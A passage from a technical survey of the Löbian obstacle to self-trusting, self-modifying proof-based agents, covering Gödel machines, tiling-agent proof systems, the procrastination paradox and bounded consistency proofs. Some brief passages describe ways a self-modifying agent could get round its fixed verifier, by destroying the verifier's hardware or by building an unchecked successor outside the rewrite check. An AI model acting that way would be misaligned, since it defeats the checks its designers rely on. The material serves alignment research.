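Soares proves that the four conditions are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. A parent that knows enough about its successor's particular choices may be able to prove the target theorem without statement 3. This becomes harder as the successor becomes more capable, which is the case Fallenstein and Soares consider in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The Alignment Forum article *Vingean reflection* illustrates the abstract reasoning this requires with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers could know that it was trying to win without predicting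 its moves, because they understood how it searched. In the formal theory, the parent likewise reasons about "every action the successor might take" instead of naming the actions, and it is for such general statements that it needs soundness.

### The value of not switching

An agent of this kind can have a simple fallback whose value is easy to estimate, such as doing nothing. A Gödel machine's fallback is to remain a Gödel machine and keep acting on whatever it proves, so both sides of its target theorem describe a prover.

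Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue that this creates a second difficulty, because the machine can't prove that its own system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the searcher might "prove" that any policy was an improvement, and it might happen to adopt the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their own method for approving successors doesn't work for Gödel machines, but they don't claim to have proved that a Gödel machine can never rewrite itself.

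A proof of consistency would help only a little. It would allow the machine to conclude that its searcher will never accept a rewrite whose target theorem the system can refute. But the searcher could still find a correct proof for an excellent rewrite tomorrow, and the machine would have to put an upper bound on the utility of that rewrite. Trust in its own soundness would not supply this bound. If the machine could assume that its future rewrites will be improvements, it would assign a higher value to continuing the search, which makes it harder to prove that switching now is better. Löb's theorem is therefore only partly responsible for the difficulty of bounding the value of continuing.

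Sometimes the environment sets the limit, as in Schmidhuber's lever example. No later policy can beat the lever, whether the system that chooses the policy is sound or inconsistent. The machine can therefore prove that it should switch without assuming that its own proofs are sound.

### Which rewrites need self-trust

Rewrites differ in how much they require the machine to assume about its later proofs.

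| Rewrite | Can the machine prove the comparison without self-trust? |
|---|---|
| Successor without a proof searcher | Yes, if it can limit the value of continuing |
| New problem solver, same searcher | Yes, if the later rewrites stay the same |
| Faster search for the same theorems | Yes, if the solver gets the time saved |
| Same axioms, new search behaviour | Only if it can limit what the successor may do |
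| Stronger axioms | Only if it can limit what the successor may do |

A successor without a proof searcher never acts on a proof, so working out its value means reasoning about an ordinary program. The machine that presses the lever can be such a successor, but it then cannot make any further improvements by proof.

If the rewrite changes only the problem solver, the same searcher appears on both sides of the comparison. If it would make the same later rewrites at the same times either way, its mistakes would affect both sides equally, and the machine would only have to compare the two solvers over the period before those rewrites. But a better solver can change which later rewrites are made, because the next one has to beat the new solver instead of the old one. The machine may therefore reject a rewrite that it would otherwise have accepted.

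Schmidhuber's agent with the empty fridge keeps this effect small by changing only its plans for the evening and leaving tomorrow's decisions as they were. He gives this agent the relaxed target theorem, so it need only prove that going to the supermarket does no harm. To do that, it must still prove that a fed agent will do at least as well tomorrow as a hungry one, whatever rewrites its searcher makes in the meantime.

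Schmidhuber considers faster search the easy case. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 unit per step. Its searcher will find the next rewrite after 400 steps, or after 200 if it runs twice as fast. Installing the faster version takes negligible time.

| Next rewrite | Present searcher | Faster searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof, earns 3 per step | 400 + 600 × 3 = 2,200 | 200 + 800 × 3 = 2,600 |
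| False theorem, earns nothing | 400 | 200 |

The faster searcher is better only if the rewrite it finds is good. If that rewrite is not known in advance, the machine needs a general reason to expect it to be good, and the obvious reason is that the machine's proofs are correct. Schmidhuber argues that the speed-up is "certainly" worthwhile, but he doesn't address this need for a general reason.

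In the discussion *AI reflection problem*, Wei Dai makes a proposal that another contributor formalises as a proof that the old and new systems prove the same statements. The machine can establish this by comparing code and axioms, without assuming that any of the statements are true. The proof shows that the new searcher is as trustworthy as the old one. In the example, however, both searchers prove the same theorem, and the speed-up still does harm if that theorem is false. A critic in the discussion makes the related objection that the agent would have to choose actions that are good if it is consistent, but can't prove that they are good without assuming its consistency.

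The machine can avoid the problem by giving its solver the time that the faster searcher saves. The searcher still finds each theorem when the old one would have, but uses only half its time. If the solver's extra work doesn't alter the later rewrites, the machine only has to prove that a solver with more time earns more. This speeds up the solver, but the machine doesn't find new rewrites any sooner.

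New search behaviour is harder to approve. If the successor tries proof techniques in a different order, or uses a neural network to suggest steps, it may find different rewrites, and their effects no longer cancel. The parent then needs statement 3 or some restriction on the successor. For example, it could limit the successor to ten solvers that it has already proved to be better than the present one. Any solver the successor chooses will then be an improvement, even if the successor's own proof is wrong. The parent could also let the successor act only on proofs in a weaker system, an option that Fallenstein and Soares mention for Gödel machines but consider undesirable.

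A successor with stronger axioms can prove everything its parent can. So if the parent could prove that all the successor's theorems were true, it would also have proved that its own were true, which Löb's theorem rules out. Adding a theorem the parent has already derived as an axiom doesn't raise this problem, but it does change the order in which the successor finds proofs.

These limits concern general arguments about whatever a successor might prove. They don't apply to the earlier case of a machine with a known lifetime in a deterministic environment that its axioms describe completely. In that case, every true target theorem has a proof by direct calculation, even one about a successor with the same axioms. But the proof may have to reproduce the rest of the machine's run step by step, and the machine must finish it before t₁, so a machine with a trillion steps left would need a shorter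 argument.

### A verifier that never changes

A contributor to *AI reflection problem* asks why the machine should be able to rewrite its proof searcher, and proposes using two programs instead. Program O acts in the world and initially does nothing. Program M is fixed, contains the utility function and a model of the world, and goes through all proofs. Whenever M proves that some program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′. M stops when it proves that the current O is optimal.

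M never has to approve a change to itself. If it compares only what O and O′ would earn by running to the end, it also doesn't have to predict its own later decisions. Suppose O would earn 100 units from now on and O′ would earn 150. M installs O′, which earns 40 units and is due to earn another 110. M will then replace O′ only with a program expected to earn more than 110, which would raise the expected total above 150. As long as M's proofs are right, no replacement lowers the expected total, and M doesn't need to prove this about itself.

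The design gives up the global optimality of Theorem 4.1. M evaluates O′ as if no better program would ever be found, so it may install a program that uses up a resource a much better program would have needed an hour later. M's search also stays as slow as it was at the start. The contributor replies that a fully self-modifying machine might take a century to find its first rewrite, and that M could use that time to make O self-modifying.

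That reply brings back the Löbian obstacle. If O′ rewrites itself based on its own proofs, M has to show that those rewrites will be good. If O′ uses the same formal system as M, the general argument fails, just as it did for A1 and A0. M could require O′ to submit each proof for checking, but then M has to remain in charge permanently, as in Weaver's arrangement.

It may be enough to keep only the proof checker and the rule for acting on proofs fixed. In the framework of Fallenstein and Soares, a suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and a verifier checks the proof. The suggester doesn't have to be trustworthy, so it could rewrite itself without proving that its changes are useful. A bad change would waste time but could not make the verifier accept an invalid proof. The agent could therefore speed up its proof search without self-trust. Such an agent is not strictly a Gödel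 machine, because part of its software changes without a proof of a target theorem.

Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, makes a related case for programs that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification has to carry a proof, properties of the whole system become provable. For example, a designer who trusts the proof checker can prove that the program will never delete a user's files, however many times it is modified, provided that no modification can replace or bypass the checker. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the designer reasons about the checker from outside.

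A fixed verifier still runs on hardware that the rest of the machine can affect. The contributor who proposed M acknowledges that O might destroy M's hardware "with its mining claws", because the design treats programs as if they existed outside the world. Another participant replies that a solution would require M to reason about itself, including what would happen if O modified it. The first contributor agrees and calls this the most important family of questions that nobody knows how to answer.

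An ordinary Gödel machine has a similar gap. Its *check()* instruction controls rewrites of its own memory, but its solver could build a second machine in the world without proving a target theorem. One participant notes that a Gödel machine therefore applies different standards to the agents it rewrites itself into and the agents that replace it in other ways.

### Bad rewrites, no rewrites or only limited ones

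The obstacle prevents proofs, and without a proof a Gödel machine keeps its present software, so the obstacle doesn't cause bad rewrites. Those come from false or inconsistent axioms. A designer who tries to get round the obstacle by adding the machine's own soundness schema to its axioms makes them inconsistent. Weaker forms of self-trust can also mislead an agent, for example into postponing a task for ever.

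The machine can still rewrite itself despite the Löbian obstacle. It can switch to the lever, give its solver the time saved by a faster searcher, or install a successor whose choices it has already evaluated. But a particular machine may make no rewrites because its axioms are too weak or it can't put an upper bound on the value of continuing.

The main threat is that the machine will make only limited kinds of rewrites. The hardest to justify are those that let a successor find new rewrites sooner or find ones its parent would have missed. Schmidhuber relies on such changes to the proof searcher when he argues that a Gödel machine can avoid the enormous constants in Hutter's algorithms. If the machine can't justify them, it may improve its solver many times and still search for proofs almost as slowly as it did at the start.

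## Proof systems that let a successor keep the same strength

A parent can approve a successor that acts on proofs if it can prove that those proofs will be right. The ladder of systems lets a parent prove this (statement 3 in Soares's list), but each successor must use a weaker system than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents describes two constructions that allow an endless series of successors, and logicians have found other systems that can prove their own reliability in some limited sense.

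### An endless sequence with a condition attached

Instead of a ladder with a lowest system, one could try a sequence with no last member, S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, in which each system consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and the soundness schema for the next:

S_n = PA + every statement "if S_(n+1) proves P, then P"

An agent that uses S₀ could approve a successor that uses S₁, which could approve one that uses S₂. All the systems have the same form, and none contains the schema for itself. The definition is circular because each system refers to the next without end. However, Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of systems satisfies the definition.

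Unfortunately, every system in that sequence is inconsistent. Let A be the statement "at least one system in the sequence is consistent", and add A to PA as an axiom. PA + A can then reason as follows:

1. Some system S_k is consistent.
2. S_k contains the soundness schema for S_(k+1), so it proves that S_(k+1) is consistent, and therefore proves A.
3. S_k therefore proves everything that PA + A proves. Since S_k is consistent, so is PA + A.

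PA + A thus proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA alone therefore proves "not A", which means that no system in the sequence is consistent. S₀ proves this too, but it also proves that S₁ is consistent, so S₀ is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every later system. The essay *Waterfall Truth Predicates* also arrives at this sequence, through an infinite series of languages, each of which can describe truth in the later ones.

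Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft repairs the sequence by attaching a condition to the schema. Let ψ(n) be the statement "the number n does not code a proof of 0=1 in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory. The new definition is:

S_n = PA + every statement "if ψ(n), then if S_(n+1) proves P, then P"

The schema also covers formulas with a variable, as it did on the ladder. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then ψ(n) is true for every n. PA can prove it for any particular n by checking that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Each system therefore proves the whole soundness schema for the next, so an agent can approve a successor at every step.

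The earlier argument now fails at line 2. That line concerns an unspecified k, so PA would have to prove that ψ(k) holds for every k. This amounts to proving that ZF is consistent, which PA can't do. We can see from outside PA that ψ(k) always holds, but PA can't rule out that it fails for some k.

The condition makes the systems consistent, but it also makes them prove something false. A version of the argument, carried out in S₀, derives a contradiction from the assumption that ZF is consistent, so S₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used S₀ would be in the same position as the machine in the counterexample to Theorem 4.1, which waited forever for a program to find a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

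The construction also appears outside this research. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit Albert Visser with an infinite sequence of consistent systems that each prove the full soundness schema for the next, and they reprove his result with the same condition about ZF.

### The button that nobody presses

The falsehoods also arise outside set theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation the next day. It presses by default and waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good.

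Suppose the agent can rely on every proof its future self might find. If it waits today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it can rely on that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can wait. The agent reasons like this every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

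The conditioned sequence is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent uses S₀ today, S₁ tomorrow and so on. S₀ proves that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof in S₁ that the button will be pressed later. By the soundness schema, whatever S₁ proves is true, so S₀ proves that the button will be pressed even if the agent waits today. Every later system proves the same about the day after, so the agent keeps waiting and the button is never pressed, contrary to what each system proved.

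In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every system in an endless series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model is an interpretation that makes the axioms true but contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary natural number. In such an interpretation the button gets pressed, but on a day whose number is one of the extra ones, and that day never comes in the real world.

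*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a similar case, in which infinitely many mathematicians have proved a theorem, each by citing her thesis advisor's proof, but nobody has ever proved it from the axioms. The essay points out that this can't happen in a sound proof system, because such a system can accept another's theorems in this general way only if the other system is weaker, and a line of advisors, each using a weaker system than her student's, would have to end.

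This makes the Löbian obstacle look more useful. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't prove that its successor's proofs will be right, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle is what prevents the paradox in set theory, and that a good way around the obstacle must also prevent the paradox.

A commenter in *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doesn't see why the paradox points to a problem that needs solving. As the commenter points out, the agent's argument passes the task from each day to the next but never shows that the process ends. The commenter is also right that the button will get pressed if the line of successors has to end, either because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a limit. A known deadline does remove the paradox, but an agent that builds one in has gone back to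 something like the ladder, where a number or an ordinal counts down with every rewrite.

### Relying on successors only for "never"

An agent may not need to rely on its successor's proofs about everything. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes joint work with Paul Christiano in which each system proves only that the next is consistent:

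C_n = PA + "if ψ(n), then C_(n+1) is consistent"

Here ψ(n) is about ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The condition again holds for every n if ZFC is consistent, so C₀ proves that C₁ is consistent, C₁ proves that C₂ is, and so on.

To show that the systems are consistent, Fallenstein supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Some smallest number n would then code a contradiction in ZFC. The condition would fail at n, so the extra axiom of C_n would have no effect and C_n would be equivalent to PA. C_(n−1) would be PA with the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to C₀. ZFC can prove that the systems in this finite sequence are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then C₀ is consistent".

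Suppose C₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that inconsistency, and from it prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so C₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The same holds for the later systems, because a contradiction in C₁ would mean that C₀ had proved a false statement about C₁. Unlike S₀, these systems are also sound, since their only axioms beyond PA are true statements about consistency.

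Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens", provided a program can check whether it has happened by any given time. Suppose C₁ proved "the reservoir never overflows after action b", and this was false. The reservoir would then overflow on some day, and a simulation up to that day would give a proof in C₁ that it overflows. C₁ would therefore be inconsistent, but C₀ proves that C₁ is consistent. C₀ can thus conclude that any such "never" statement that C₁ proves is true, which is the step A1 was missing.

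C₀ can't extend this to the statement that the button gets pressed at some time. Even if that statement is false, no single day can show this, so the argument from consistency doesn't apply. The agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

Each successor is still slightly weaker than the system before it. C₀ proves everything that C₁ proves, and also that C₁ is consistent, which C₁ can't prove. But no system is weaker than PA. Fallenstein also compares the systems' proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of mathematical strength. Since ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, all the systems have the same one from some point on.

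Logicians already knew that such a sequence exists. Łełyk and Walsh attribute the result to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay. They credit the same three with showing its limit, which is that PA cannot prove, as one general statement, that every system in the sequence proves the next one consistent.

Fallenstein and Soares apply this to agents that maximise reward. They give later rewards less weight, so that the weights have a finite total. The statement that action a is at least as good as the default then becomes:

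for all times m and n, (weighted reward of a up to m) + (all the weight left after m) ≥ (weighted reward of the default up to n)

If the rewards and weights are computable, checking this for any particular m and n takes a finite calculation, so the whole statement has the same form as "never". A weight that halves every day also resolves the button puzzle. Pressing the button today is worth 1 and pressing it tomorrow is worth ½, so waiting is worse, and a sound system can't prove that waiting is at least as good.

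According to Łełyk and Walsh, a program can list an endless sequence of proof systems in which each system is right whenever it proves that something will happen at some time, and each proves that the next is right in the same way. If an agent using such a system waits because it has proved that a later agent will press the button, a later agent will press it. But Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov showed that no program can list an endless sequence of systems that are all right when they prove statements such as "from some day on, the reservoir never overflows again", and that each prove this of the next. Łełyk and Walsh do construct sequences of this kind that no program can list, but an agent would have no way to use them.

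### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction keeps one formal system for all the agents. It adds a symbol κ to PA that stands for some natural number, but no axiom fixes which one. The new axioms are:

if κ > 0, then if T_κ proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)

P(κ) can be any statement, whether or not it mentions κ. A theorem of T_κ therefore counts as true only after every κ in it has been lowered by 1, and only if κ was positive to begin with. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for any value of some parameter.

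Suppose an agent may do b only if T_κ proves "if I do b, the reservoir won't overflow in the next κ days". A1 is in charge today and considers handing over to A0, which follows the same rule. If κ is 0, A1 has nothing to prove. If κ is positive, A1 checks directly that the reservoir won't overflow today. It knows from A0's code that A0 will act tomorrow only if T_κ proves that the reservoir won't overflow in the κ days from then. The axiom lets A1 conclude that it won't overflow for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Adding today gives κ days, which is what A1 had to prove. A0 can later approve a successor in the same way, and so can every agent after it.

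Löb's theorem would apply if T_κ proved "if P is provable, then P", but the axioms supply this only when κ > 0. Making that condition part of the statement doesn't help. If P is "if κ > 0, then Q", a proof of P gives "if κ − 1 > 0, then Q", which yields Q only when κ is at least 2. The conclusion is always one level weaker than the statement proved, so the assumption in line 1 of Löb's argument is never available.

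T_κ is also sound, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect and all the theorems are true. If all the theorems are true when κ is 5, then the new axioms are true when κ is 6, because they mean only that the theorems hold for 5. The theorems are then true for 6 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every larger number. Someone outside the system can therefore conclude that the reservoir is safe for any number of days.

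The agents themselves never reach that conclusion, because they prove safety only for κ days and don't know how large κ is. Any theorem of T_κ that doesn't mention κ was already a theorem of PA, since the proof must still work when κ is 0. Each handover also loses some strength, even though the axioms stay the same. If a successor proves "if κ > 7, then P" for a P that doesn't mention κ, its parent may conclude only "if κ > 8, then P". The construction resembles the descending sequence of theories, but with an unspecified number of levels.

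An agent that uses T_κ avoids the procrastination paradox. The statement that the button gets pressed at some time contains no κ, so a successor's proof of it lets the parent conclude only that if κ > 0, the button gets pressed, which is not enough to justify waiting. For the same reason, the agent can't delegate such a goal at all. It can only delegate goals that count steps, such as keeping the reservoir safe for κ days.

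### Reflection in a working theorem prover

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented some of this in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which can describe sets and functions as well as numbers. The reflection principle they implemented has the form "if P is provable, then P".

They needed the extra assumption that a large cardinal exists, which here means a set so big that HOL can't prove it exists. They used this set to construct a model of HOL inside HOL, a collection of objects about which all of HOL's theorems are true. A statement could mean one thing inside the model and another outside it, so for a given statement P, their program produces a proof that the two meanings agree. If HOL proves P, then P is true in the model and so true outside it.

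This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the principle depends on the extra assumption but covers only proofs in HOL without it. Using the principle once lets an agent move to a successor whose proof system is one step weaker. For more steps, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and describe model polymorphism, in which the unspecified parameter refers to a level of this hierarchy instead of a bare number. They intended it for verifying programs that replace themselves, but they implemented only tools for reasoning about such programs, not a self-replacing agent.

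The work shows that a machine can handle the bookkeeping, which is difficult. But the assumptions are just as strong, so a designer who doubts that the large cardinals exist has no more reason than before to believe the agent's conclusions.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver, who introduced the arrangement where one agent only supplies proofs to another, also proposes a different notion of self-trust in the same paper. He adds a predicate to PA that means a statement is "assertible", roughly that there are adequate grounds for affirming it. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, but it can't prove in general that assertible statements are true, since the soundness schema would then follow and Löb's theorem would apply.

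Weaver uses intuitionistic logic for this predicate, so the system doesn't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible. This keeps paradoxical sentences from producing a contradiction. The system can refute the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", but it doesn't prove that the sentence isn't assertible. It proves only that if the sentence were assertible, a contradiction would be assertible too.

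An agent could then use a weaker standard and accept any action it has proved to be assertibly safe. If A0 acts only on proofs that an action is safe, A1 can prove that all of A0's actions are assertibly safe, and approve it. But if A0 also uses the weaker standard, A1 can prove only that it is assertible that A0's actions are assertibly safe, which has one more layer of assertibility than A1's rule allows. If the system could always drop the extra layer, it would prove "if it is provable that P is assertible, then P is assertible" for every P. By Löb's theorem, every statement would then be assertible, including the statement that a dangerous action, such as closing every gate in a flood, is safe.

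Some proposals change the logic more drastically and allow contradictions. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, so a system can contain its own soundness schema without becoming useless. In the best-known version, Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a statement can be both true and false, and one may not always infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Löb's proof uses this inference repeatedly, so it fails in this logic, but ordinary proofs about programs use the inference too. An agent might also prove both that an action achieves its goal and that it doesn't. It would need a rule to act only on uncontradicted proofs, and proving that a successor's proofs are uncontradicted looks very much like the original problem.

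### Arithmetic too weak for Gödel's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to systems with enough arithmetic. Starting in the 1990s, Dan Willard looked for systems with slightly less arithmetic and found some that prove their own consistency. Systems in one family prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. They can still multiply particular numbers and check the result.

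Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2¹¹, or 2,048, while ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, which has more than 300 digits. Codes of proofs are very large numbers, and the usual proof of Gödel's theorem requires the system to prove that certain codes exist.

Willard's systems of this kind prove that no contradiction has a proof without cuts, the lemmas that Gentzen showed to be dispensable. This affects lines 4 and 5 of Löb's argument, which combine a proof of "if P, then Q" with a proof of P. That step is a cut. Removing it can lengthen the proof enormously, and a system that doesn't prove multiplication is defined for all numbers can't show that a number large enough to encode the result exists. The restriction is harsher for ordinary proofs, which allow lemmas. Solovay found that a system can't prove that no ordinary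 proof leads to a contradiction if it proves that every number has a successor, even if it proves nothing more about growth.

Willard also showed that such a system can adopt, in a suitable translation, every statement that something never happens which a stronger theory such as PA can prove. An agent using the system might therefore start with many safety theorems. It would have trouble proving new ones about programs, because even a routine argument about running time may require multiplying two unknown numbers. Proving its own consistency may also not be enough for the agent to approve a successor. Fallenstein's argument uses the fact that if the reservoir overflows on some day, there is a proof that it does, and a weak system may be unable to show that such a long proof exists.

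### Selector proofs

Sergei Artemov argues in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem, which shows that PA can't prove the single statement "for every number n, n does not code a proof of 0=1". But he reads consistency as a series of statements, one for each n, and asks for a method that proves them all.

Artemov calls such a method a selector proof. It consists of a program that takes any n and prints a proof in PA that n doesn't code a proof of 0=1, together with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. The second proof matters because a program that just checked each n would always succeed if PA is consistent, but PA couldn't prove that it does. His program instead examines the finitely many formulas in the derivation that n codes. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity, so the program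 can write a proof that every line of this derivation is true, and hence that the last line isn't 0=1.

Artemov holds that this is what mathematicians originally meant by consistency, since it rules out a contradiction in any derivation someone might produce. Critics reply that consistency is the general statement, and that PA can get to it from the selector proof only by assuming that whatever PA proves is true. Because both sides agree about what PA proves, much of the dispute is about what "consistency" means.

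An agent needs the general statement, because A1 must approve A0 before A0 has found its proofs. A selector proof helps once a particular derivation is available, but by then A1 could check the derivation itself. Soundness even has a trivial selector. For any number n and statement P, PA can prove "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code such a proof, that proof establishes P and therefore the conditional. If it doesn't, PA can prove that it doesn't. PA can also prove that this method always works, but A1 still can't approve A0 because, as with Goodstein's theorem, PA can prove each case but not the general statement.

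### What each construction keeps

Fallenstein's sequence looks like the best choice for a designer who only wants to prevent something from ever happening, because it is sound and assumes little that mathematicians doubt. None of the other systems gives an agent everything that full self-trust would.

| Construction | Strength a successor keeps | Assumptions added | Can agents put off the button for ever? |
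|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned sequence with full soundness | At least PA | Axioms that imply ZF is inconsistent | Yes |
| Fallenstein's sequence | At least PA, minus one consistency statement each time | ZFC is consistent | No |
| Parametric polymorphism | Same axioms, conclusions one level weaker | An unspecified number κ | No |
| Model polymorphism in HOL | Same logic, one level lower | An infinite hierarchy of large cardinals | No, if the assumption is true |
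| Weaver's assertibility | Same system | A new predicate and its axioms | Only if they can drop layers of "assertible" |
| Willard's theories | Same weak system | None, but not every pair of numbers provably has a product | No, consistency doesn't justify waiting |
| Artemov's selector proofs | No general approval of a successor | None | No, they can't justify waiting |

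## Bounded proofs and probabilistic beliefs as ways to self-trust

A parent only needs to trust the proofs that its successor will have time to write. A machine that runs for 10¹² steps and writes at most one symbol per step can't finish a proof longer than 10¹² symbols. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but it can prove that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction. An agent can also settle for beliefs that are probably right.

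### Proving that there is no short contradiction

For a formal system T, let Con(n) be the statement "no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If T is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every string of up to n symbols, but there are about 2ⁿ of them. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T also has a proof of polynomial length, meaning no longer than some fixed power of n. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that Peano arithmetic, standard set theory and many systems with finitely many axioms do have such proofs, a result he first published in 1986.

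Like Artemov's selector proofs, these proofs use a definition of truth that covers only formulas up to a fixed level of complexity. That is enough because a proof of n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols. Pudlák kept the proofs short, and for some systems their length is only a constant multiple of n.

The proofs can't be very short, though. Friedman adapted Gödel's argument to the sentence "This sentence has no proof in T of at most n symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, and T could also disprove it by a simple calculation, which would make T inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true, and any proof of it has more than n symbols. But T can derive it from Con(n) fairly briefly, so Con(n) can't have a very short proof. Friedman's lower bound was n^ε for some ε above 0, and Pudlák gives one of about n/(log n)² for some systems.

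A machine doesn't have to search for these proofs. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can write the proof of Con(n) in time polynomial in n, and even a weak theory of arithmetic proves that the program always succeeds. The designer of a Gödel machine could supply this program, and a proof technique could call it with a single instruction.

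### What a known lifetime buys

Con(n) is enough for A1 to trust A0's claims about a limited period. Suppose A0 will open a gate only if it has proved in T that the reservoir won't overflow within a year. If that claim were false, a simulation of the year would contradict it, as in Fallenstein's argument about "never" statements. If A0's proof has at most a symbols and the record of the simulation has at most s, the resulting proof of a contradiction would have roughly a + s symbols. Once A1 has proved Con(n) for an n safely above this total, it can conclude that any such claim by A0 is true.

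A1 can therefore approve A0 even though both use T. It needs no new axiom, and A0 doesn't have to use a weaker system. As with the finite case of Theorem 4.1, the argument requires axioms that describe the environment completely enough for a simulation to settle the claim.

The length of the proof depends on how many future steps the claims cover. Suppose a machine has 10¹² steps left to run and recording a simulation takes 100 symbols per step. To cover claims about its whole lifetime, it needs n to be about 10¹⁴. Even if the proof of Con(n) had only n symbols, writing it would take 100 lifetimes. For claims about the next 10⁷ steps, n is about 10⁹, and writing a proof of n symbols takes a thousandth of the machine's lifetime. That proof is about as long as the record of one simulated run, but it covers every run, whatever the inputs. The actual proofs could be much longer. *Goedel's Second*,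 which looks back on the 1979 work, describes the status of "hard numbers" for the systems mathematicians actually use as "rather unclear".

A1 needs a larger bound if A0 must approve successors too. A0's approval of the next agent will contain a proof of a bounded consistency statement, and A1's bound must be large enough to cover that proof. If a proof of Con(n) takes 10n symbols, A1's bound must be at least ten times A0's. Each agent therefore needs a larger bound than its successor, just as each needed a stronger system in the ladder of systems. If the last approval in a line of agents uses a bound of a million symbols, the agent six generations earlier needs a bound of 10¹² symbols.

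As with selector proofs, T proves that for every n it has a proof of Con(n), but A1 still has to write the proof out.

The designer could add Con(10¹⁴) to T as a one-line axiom, which is safe because T already proves it. A1 could then approve a successor that uses T with little computation, but not one that uses the enlarged system. A short proof that cites the new axiom may correspond to a proof in T of more than 10¹⁴ symbols, which the axiom doesn't cover.

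Bounded proofs probably can't justify trust in successors with stronger axioms. Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for the theory formed by adding to T the axiom that T is consistent. The known proofs amount to a brute-force search for a contradiction and have exponential length. Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon, since proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

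Some weaker additions need only short proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for a system that adds "slow consistency", a weakened consistency statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Pudlák also reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš, who constructed other unprovable axioms of this kind.

A proof of Con(n) in T is no evidence that T is reliable, because an inconsistent system would prove it too. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers someone who doubts Peano arithmetic but accepts a weaker system. If conjectures by Pudlák and others are right, any proof in the weaker system rules out only contradictions in Peano arithmetic that are much shorter than the proof itself, so it may not persuade her that searching for a contradiction is pointless. A1, however, already acts on what T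 proves, so a proof of Con(n) gives it a premise it was missing for approving A0.

### Löb's theorem for provers with a length limit

Löb's theorem has a version for limited provers, which Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved. Let □[m]P mean "T proves P in at most m symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose T proves, as one general theorem, that

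for every k above some number: if □[f(k)] p(k), then p(k)

Here f(k) is the limit on the length of proofs. If f grows faster than every power of log k, as f(k) = k does, then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

Applying a general theorem to a particular case adds little to the length of a proof. For k = 10¹², one only has to write in a number with 13 digits. Critch follows the steps of Löb's argument and keeps track of the proof lengths. He finds that the length of the proof for each case grows only about as fast as a power of log k, so for large k the proof fits within the limit f(k) and Löb's argument still holds.

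This is compatible with Pudlák's result. If p(k) is 0=1 and f(k) = k, the assumption becomes "Con(k) holds for every large k", and a consistent T can't prove that. T can still prove Con(k) for each k separately, with a proof that gets longer as k increases. The Löbian obstacle therefore still applies when an agent wants one argument it can reuse for every proof length.

A short argument for trusting proofs up to a single large limit would also cause trouble. Suppose A1 had a 1,000-symbol proof that gate 3 is safe if its safety can be proved in at most 10⁹ symbols. The same tracking of lengths would turn this into a proof that gate 3 is safe, without using any facts about the gate. An agent can justify trusting proofs up to a given length, but the justification can't be far shorter than that length.

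MIRI notes that some readers had objected to earlier work on proof-based agents because it relied on infinite computation. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes from his theorem that infinite resources "are not to blame for the weirdness".

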